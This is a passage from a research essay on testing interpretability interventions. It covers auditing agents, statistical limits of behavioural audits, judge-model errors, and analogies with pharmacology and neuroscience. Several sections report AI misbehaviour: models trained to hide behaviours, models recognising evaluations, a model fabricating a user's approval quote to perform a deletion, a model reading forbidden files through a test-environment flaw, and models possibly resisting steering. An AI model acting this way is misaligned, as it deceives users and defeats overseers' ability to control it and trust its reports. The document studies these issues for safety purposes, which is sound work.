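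### Audits that choose their own prompts

An auditing agent is a language model that tests another model, choosing its prompts as it goes, following up on odd answers and reporting suspected problems. To measure how often such agents succeed, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained further not to admit it.

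The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many different texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activations helped less. Sparse autoencoder features made little difference, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

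These rates are probably higher than a real audit would achieve. The agent was told there was something to find, and wrong guesses were not penalised. In practice, someone would have to check all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right.

Even so, one clean audit proves little. Suppose that half of all altered models have a serious hidden side effect, and that an agent finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, the agent would pass the 50 without a side effect and 21 that have one, so the chance that a model that passes has a hidden side effect is 21/71, or about 30%. Three independent audits would miss only about 7% of such side effects. But repeated audits are unlikely to be independent, because some models are much harder to audit than others. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of investigations of models trained on documents describing the behaviour,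 but far less often on models trained on demonstrations.

Developers run much larger audits before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 investigations. An investigator model simulated users, tools and files in about 2,100 scenarios, and a judge model scored every transcript on several dozen dimensions. The scenarios can elicit unexpected behaviour, but the judge still scores it against a preset list. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. A researcher could make such a comparison by running the same scenarios on a model with and without an intervention.

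### How rare an effect a clean result can rule out

Suppose the altered model never shows some behaviour in $n$ independent prompts. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a side effect appears in none of n prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Zero cases in 300 prompts is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a single case.

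The same rule applies to the 17 correct choices on harmful advice. Zero errors in 17 trials is compatible with an error rate of up to 16%, or an accuracy as low as 84%. The approximation gives an error rate of up to 18% because it is less exact for small samples.

If an audit of 4,100 investigations found no cases of a behaviour, the behaviour could still occur at a rate of up to 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400. If it occurred in 1 of every 10,000 investigations, the same audit would miss it 66% of the time. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of investigations could characterise the rarest behaviours well and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

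The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the prompts resemble real use, and that the judge catches every case. Each of these assumptions can easily fail. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts provide less evidence than one response to each of 300 prompts, because a side effect that depends on the prompt's subject will appear in most of the ten or in none. If the judge catches only 60% of cases, the limit rises from $3/n$ to $5/n$, so 300 clean prompts are consistent with a rate of up to 1.7%.

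For behaviours scored on a scale, the equivalent limit is the smallest detectable effect, usually defined as the true change that an experiment would detect 80% of the time. For a single test at the 5% level, it is about 2.8 standard errors. Suppose steering changes a score by an amount that varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 96 prompts, the standard error is $0.4/\sqrt{96} = 0.041$ and the smallest detectable effect is 0.11. Halving it would take four times as many prompts.

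Ong and colleagues report that the smallest effect their design could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They set every non-significant entry in their matrix of side effects to zero, so a zero means that any effect was probably smaller than about 0.12 points.

### False alarms among thousands of comparisons

Testing many behaviours produces false positives. Ong and colleagues steered 52 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B and measured each one's effect on 66 others, for a total of 3,432 comparisons. Even if steering had no side effects, about 172 of those comparisons would still be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance.

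The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each result would then need a p-value below 0.000015. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real effects.

Both Ong and colleagues and Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. A researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with

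$$\frac{i}{m}\, q$$

where $q$ is the share of false alarms that the researcher will accept, usually 0.05. The last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold marks the cutoff, and everything up to that rank counts as a finding. The table shows an invented example with ten comparisons.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | Yes |
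| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7–10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035–0.050 | No |

The second p-value is above its threshold but still counts as a finding because the fourth is below its threshold. Using no correction would give six findings, and Bonferroni would give only one.

In Gemma-3-4B, about 1,100 of the 3,432 comparisons passed this correction. With $q$ at 0.05, up to about 57 of those are likely to be false alarms. The matrix is therefore good evidence that side effects are common, but a researcher who relies on a single entry should measure it again on new prompts.

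The results for the unlearned model in Pope and colleagues' study give some reassurance about false alarms in open-ended searches. On the 135 groups of questions about traits, no description passed in any of the three runs, even though this model had the most ratings per description and so the most sensitive test. A researcher can check a new search more directly by comparing the original model with itself, because any difference the search finds is then a false alarm.

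Each added comparison makes the correction for multiple comparisons stricter, so testing a long list of minor behaviours can hide an effect on an important one. If one control behaviour matters more than the rest, such as refusing harmful requests, it is better to name it before the experiment and test it on its own.

### "No significant change" and "no worse than"

Papers often report that steering caused no significant change in some control behaviour. This can mean that the behaviour stayed the same or that the experiment was too small to detect a change. To show that an intervention is safe in some respect, a researcher has to choose the largest acceptable loss (the margin) in advance and show that the true loss is very probably smaller. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test.

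Suppose the margin is a loss of three percentage points in exam accuracy. The table gives three possible results.

| Questions per model | Accuracy before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant change? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70% → 68% | −7.7 to +3.7 | No | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 70% → 69% | −2.8 to +0.8 | No | Yes |
| 50,000 | 70% → 69.2% | −1.4 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |

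The first experiment found no significant change, but a loss of seven points would also fit its data. The third found a significant loss that is too small to matter by the chosen standard. Only the interval distinguishes these cases, so it is worth reporting for every control behaviour. (The intervals here treat the two sets of answers as independent. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question usually makes the intervals narrower.)

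Choosing the margin means judging how much harm is acceptable, which statistics can't determine. A three-point drop might be fine for exam accuracy but far too large for the rate at which a model refuses requests about weapons. The test proves nothing if the researcher chooses the margin after seeing the results.

A claim that all 66 control behaviours stay within their margins needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Every test must succeed to support the claim, so adding tests does not make a false claim more likely to pass, but it does make a true claim harder to establish. If each test has a 90% chance of succeeding when the behaviour is unchanged, and the tests are independent, all 66 will succeed only about once in a thousand experiments.

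### Errors by judge models

Almost all of these results depend on a judge model, and the choice of judge can change the findings. Pope and colleagues repeated their search with three judges. For the model with edited facts, an average of 29 descriptions passed with Qwen3, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with Gemini. The ranking of the alterations, from reasoning training to unlearning, was the same with all three judges, but only between about a fifth and two thirds of their top-rated descriptions overlapped.

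Two of the researchers judged whether 60 descriptions matched the trait they had planted, and they agreed on 77%. The judge model agreed with one of them on 83% and the other on 77%. A judge model can hardly do better than this when the question is vague.

If a judge has the same error rates on both models, a comparison will underestimate a side effect but will not show one that doesn't exist. Suppose the judge catches 60% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of normal responses. If the true rate rises from 0% to 1%, the measured rate rises from 2% to 2.58%. But when a behaviour is rare, most of the responses the judge flags will be normal. Among 10,000 responses with one real case, this judge would flag about 200 normal ones, so someone has to read the flagged responses.

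Mistakes that differ between the models are more dangerous, because they can make the models look different when they aren't. For example, a judge that favours long answers will score a model higher if steering has made it wordier. Knowing who wrote the text may also bias a judge. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 grade the same examples of bad behaviour under different labels, and the model was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written them. Hiding the labels removes this bias.

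### Long conversations and artificial tests

Many side effects may appear only after several turns, as the loss of coherence did in Herbster and colleagues' compassion experiment. Pope and colleagues limited responses to 112 tokens and tested only single turns, so their search could not have found such effects.

In the auditing experiments, the format mattered a lot, and no single format was best for every hidden behaviour. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 investigations using ordinary chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read transcripts from Petri, a tool that holds long conversations with a model. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, adding the transcripts reduced the number of successful investigations from 60 to 37.

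Low rates per response also add up over a conversation. If a model misbehaves in 1% of responses, independently each time, it will misbehave at least once in 39% of conversations with 50 responses. A clean result on 300 single prompts is compatible with a 1% rate per response. The true figure could be higher if one mistake makes the next more likely.

The blind spots Anthropic lists for its audit include very long tasks, work involving several models, languages other than English and the realism of the simulations. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, although this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. In a simulated emotional-support conversation with Mythos 5.1, a tool that translates activations into text described the exchange as a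 graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that suppress a model's internal representations of being evaluated and then repeat tests of its behaviour, including multi-turn audits. If the model behaves worse under suppression, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But suppression can have side effects of its own, so the comparison needs matched random controls.

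### Monitoring after deployment

Some side effects are so rare that only real use will reveal them. Anthropic uses an automated system to monitor its staff's use of its models. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, the system found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quote from the user approving it. This rate includes only what the system noticed, so the true rate may be higher.

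Records of earlier use become more valuable once someone knows what to look for. An outside tester found that, in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have had access to. The tester then searched older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing.

Monitoring an intervention also requires a comparison group, because users, prompts and other parts of the system change over time. A developer could leave the intervention off for a random share of conversations and compare them with the rest. Even with this comparison, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000 conversations takes about 235,000 conversations in each group, for an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level.

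Users can report problems too, but they need to know that something has changed. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a 2026 commentary, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would, without telling the user, steer the model away from helping to develop frontier models. After strong criticism, it changed the policy within 48 hours, and users now see when the system switches them to another model. Under the original plan, a user who received an odd answer would have had no reason to suspect steering.

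## How far the comparison with drugs holds

The argument for borrowing tests from pharmacology has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pharmacologists and interpretability researchers both intervene in systems that they only partly understand.
2. The effect of an intervention depends on its dose.
3. Targets serve several functions, so changing one function tends to change others.
4. Knowing how an intervention works does not guarantee the outcome.
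5. Interpretability researchers therefore need the kinds of test that pharmacologists use.

All four premises are true of language models in some form, but often for different reasons than in medicine, and the differences affect which tests carry over. For example, understanding is partial in both fields. *The Missing Enzymes* (Maciag and Karamyan, 2025) reports that lack of efficacy accounts for nearly half of failures among new drug candidates and toxicity for about 30%, partly because nobody can observe everything a drug does in the body. A researcher can read every weight and activation in a language model, but often doesn't know what they do.

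### Doses without a shared unit

The effects of drugs and steering directions both depend on dose and setting. Farinde notes that a drug may produce only a partial response in one tissue and a full response in another. Similarly, a steering direction can have different maximum effects in different settings.

Unlike drug doses, steering doses have no unit that is comparable across models. A milligram is the same amount in every patient, even if patients respond to it differently. In Pinto's experiments, the highest dose tested was 13 in one model and 4,096 in another. For steering towards refusal, EC50 fell from chat to an agent program by about 70 times as much in Gemma-3-12B as in Qwen2.5-7B in absolute terms. Yet the agent needed 62% of the chat dose in Gemma and 63% in Qwen, so the proportional shifts were almost the same. Such ratios make changes comparable across models, but they cannot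 convert a dose for one model into a dose for another.

### What a screening panel covers

Small-molecule drugs act on about 6 to 12 targets on average. Developers usually test a new compound against a panel of receptors, enzymes and other proteins besides its intended target. They judge selectivity by comparing the compound's effect on its target with its effects on the rest of the panel, so a drug can look selective because the panel omits a protein it disturbs.

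Maciag and Karamyan examined 85 published studies that each screened at least 30 targets. Enzymes other than kinases made up only 11% of all the targets screened, and 19 of the studies included none. Research by the drug company Amgen had implicated the same broad class of enzymes in 23% of adverse events. These enzymes made up a larger share of targets, 18%, when the drug itself targeted an enzyme, probably because companies tend to test close relatives of the intended target. Steering papers tend to have the opposite gap. Goyal and Daumé found that most leave out behaviours closely related to the target.

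American and European regulators let drug developers choose most of the targets they screen for unintended effects, but both require one test for every new drug, on a heart ion channel linked to fatal arrhythmias. In 2012, four companies proposed a panel of 44 targets. The six enzymes on it are now the enzymes that developers screen most often, which suggests that a shared list can change practice without legal force. Steering papers could likewise all test the same control behaviour, and refusal of harmful requests is an obvious candidate.

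However, a panel for behaviours can never be complete, because there is no full inventory of behaviours to test. *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* puts a typical drug panel at about 70 to 200 targets, but for some newer kinds of drug, developers screen the whole genome or all the proteins in a cell.

Drug panels and steering tests also measure different things. A panel tests whether a drug acts on a protein in the laboratory, but that action may have no effect in the body because another gene or pathway compensates. The nearest equivalent in a model is the cosine similarity between a steering direction and the directions for other behaviours, which poorly predicted the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured. Test sets such as SteerScope measure behaviour directly, so they are closer to a clinical trial than to a screening panel.

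Even a perfectly selective drug can do harm through its intended target. *A proteomic platform to identify off-target proteins* links roughly 75% of adverse reactions to what a drug does to its targets, intended or not. Similarly, changing the intended component of a model can cause side effects if that component serves several behaviours.

### Evidence of mechanism and evidence of outcome

People who survive a heart attack are more likely to have irregular heartbeats and to die suddenly. Doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths, but a large trial found that the drugs increased mortality. *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) discusses this case alongside the old advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which seemed likely to stop them choking on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that the advice had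 led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths.

The irregular heartbeat was a surrogate outcome, something doctors measured in place of the outcome they cared about. Interpretability researchers also use surrogates, such as the probability of a single answer token or an activation's position along a probe's direction. A change in the surrogate is evidence about the mechanism, but researchers can only tell whether the model's behaviour changed as intended by checking its full responses.

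Parkkinen and colleagues argue that in many such cases, people had relied on a plausible story about the mechanism without examining the evidence for it. They do not conclude that doctors should ignore mechanisms. Good evidence of a mechanism can also show who is at risk. The HIV drug abacavir caused a life-threatening reaction in about 5% of patients, and doctors could not tell in advance which ones. Researchers compared the reaction with similar reactions to other drugs and traced the risk to a gene variant. Screening for it has since greatly reduced the number of cases. Nobody seems to have found a comparable marker for the prompts on which a steering vector backfires.

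Evidence of mechanism also helps researchers decide whether an effect will carry over to a new population. According to Parkkinen and colleagues, the new population must have a sufficiently similar mechanism and must not have another mechanism that masks its effect. Both conditions apply to models. Finding the same kind of attention head in a second model meets only the first condition, because a backup head might hide the effect of ablating it.

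A good outcome does not show that researchers have correctly identified the mechanism behind it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that a feature can still help control a model even when researchers have misinterpreted it.

### Receptors, patients and tolerance

Drugs bind to particular molecules, and pharmacologists can test whether two drugs compete for the same site. Naloxone blocks the effects of morphine, for example, but a larger dose of morphine can overcome the block. A steering direction has no fixed receptor. The researcher adds it to the residual stream, where any later layer may respond to it, sometimes through a route the model does not normally use. Subtracting the same direction cancels the addition before it reaches any later layer, so the cancellation does not show which components would have responded.

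Steering one model on 200 prompts is more like measuring one patient 200 times (an n-of-1 study) than measuring 200 patients. Adding prompts makes the result more precise for that model, but showing how far it generalises to other models requires testing more of them. Pinto therefore counts models, so the two experiments on Qwen2.5-7B count as one case. Users can also keep rewriting a prompt until the model fails, so the failure rate on ordinary prompts may be a poor guide to the risk from someone who is looking for failures.

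Patients can build up tolerance to a drug. According to Farinde, drugs can change the number of receptors and how strongly they bind, which alters later responses and can make stopping dangerous. Clonidine, for example, reduces the number or sensitivity of certain receptors, and stopping it suddenly can cause a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A model with fixed weights cannot build up tolerance between runs, because each new conversation starts from the same state no matter how often the model has been steered before. Within a single conversation, though, steering can have lasting effects because the steered text and the states stored from it remain in the context.

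Something like tolerance can develop if training continues under steering. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that a refusal vector had less effect on a model after the model was trained with the vector applied, plausibly because the training data taught the opposite behaviour and the weights changed to counteract the vector. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, speculates that future models might notice steering and resist it, as people on LSD can recognise the drug's effects and push back. Such resistance would differ from tolerance because it could happen the first time a researcher steered the model.

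### Comparisons that only a model allows

Most drug trials compare patients who take a drug with other patients who don't. If 10% more patients recover with the drug, it may have helped 10% and harmed nobody, or helped 30% and harmed 20%. With a model, a researcher can tell these cases apart by running every prompt both with and without the intervention. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) did this with steering that makes a small model rely more on text in the prompt. At strength 20, the steering helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none.

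The same experiment also tested a random direction of matched size at each dose. At strength 10, steering changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.019, and the random direction changed them by 0.011. At strength 40, the figures were 0.303 and 0.181. More than half of the change can therefore be attributed to the size of the push rather than its specific direction.

Running the same prompt twice isolates the intervention's effect only if nothing else changes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has the model always choose the most likely token, which removes random variation between runs. It also includes a run at strength zero, which would reveal any difference between the software used for steering and the software that produced the original responses. Because every run starts from an identical copy of the model, researchers can increase the strength until the output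 collapses and then start again, which they could not do with patients.

### Neuroscience as a rival comparison

Neuroscience may be a closer match for ablation, because neuroscientists also silence parts of a network and observe how behaviour changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use neuroscience as their guide and warn that showing a component affects a behaviour does not reveal what the component does.

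Their main example comes from *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill. But rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still perform it 5 to 10 days later, without any practice in between. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the team noticed the discrepancy after accidentally damaging one rat's brain during an injection.

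Otchy and colleagues found the same pattern in zebra finches. Silencing a brain area called Nif reduced the birds' songs to the unstructured sounds of young birds. Birds with permanent damage to Nif resumed singing two days after the damage, with songs much like their old ones. To see why, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain and recorded from HVC, a song area that receives input from it. In the four birds with the most complete damage, HVC's activity was abnormal at first but recovered over the next few days. The sudden loss of input had apparently disrupted HVC, which could produce the song without Nif once it had adjusted. Otchy and colleagues call a role like Nif's "permissive", meaning that the behaviour depends on the area's activity in the short term but not on any information from it.

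An ablation in a frozen model is more like the muscimol injection than the permanent damage. Later layers receive unusual input without any training to adapt to it, so the ablation can make a component look more important than it is. Self-repair can make the component look less important, and a single ablation score may include both effects. Mean ablation should make the input to later layers less unusual. A researcher could also keep the component ablated, continue training on text that does not exercise the behaviour, and test whether the behaviour returns. If it did, the component's role was probably permissive.

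Even then, the model might have found a new way to produce the behaviour. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, finches recovered their songs after researchers permanently silenced many inhibitory neurons, although the disruption lasted 30 to 90 days and some brain activity stayed abnormal.

Neuroscience also offers a test of selectivity, the double dissociation, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends for models. Suppose ablating component A lowers arithmetic scores by 30 points and grammar scores by 2. This may only mean that arithmetic is easier to disrupt. If ablating component B lowers grammar scores by 30 points and arithmetic scores by 2, that can't explain both results. The check is useful because some behaviours change easily whatever a researcher steers.

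### Causal inference without the drug terms

Critics of the drug comparison could say that causal inference already supplies everything useful in it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes ablations and brain lesions using the same simple causal model, with an input, an output and a variable for whether the part is intact. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the test for selectivity without mentioning drugs, and the framework of Joshi and colleagues does not depend on the comparison either.

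This is right as a matter of logic. The best reply is practical: thinking in terms of doses and side effects prompts researchers to run tests they might otherwise omit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide an example. They studied how models judge whether statements are true, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. If a component's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with a value $v$ corresponds to a dose of

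$$\lambda = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 swaps their values. Suppose the activation is 4 on the true statement and 10 on the false one. Replacing the 4 with zero gives a dose of 14/6 = 2.33, which more than doubles the signal that the ablation should remove. Replacing it with an average activation of 8 gives −0.33, which reverses the signal at a third of its original strength.

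Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose to study self-repair. A single ablation cannot show whether a later component becomes active in response or was already opposing the signal. Across doses from −1 to 1, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later neurons and directions they tested changed roughly linearly with dose, and 52 of those moved against the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each contribution's range. This suggests that much of the apparent repair comes from components that already opposed the signal in the intact model, although the test covered only one task and components chosen for their links to words about truth.

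Ahmad and colleagues also describe their experiment in terms of causal inference, so the drug terms were not essential. Nobody seems to have compared papers that use drug terms with papers that don't, so we don't know whether the terms generally lead to better experiments. They can also give false reassurance. "Therapeutic window" sounds as if someone has checked for harm, when the researcher may have checked only that the model's text still makes sense.
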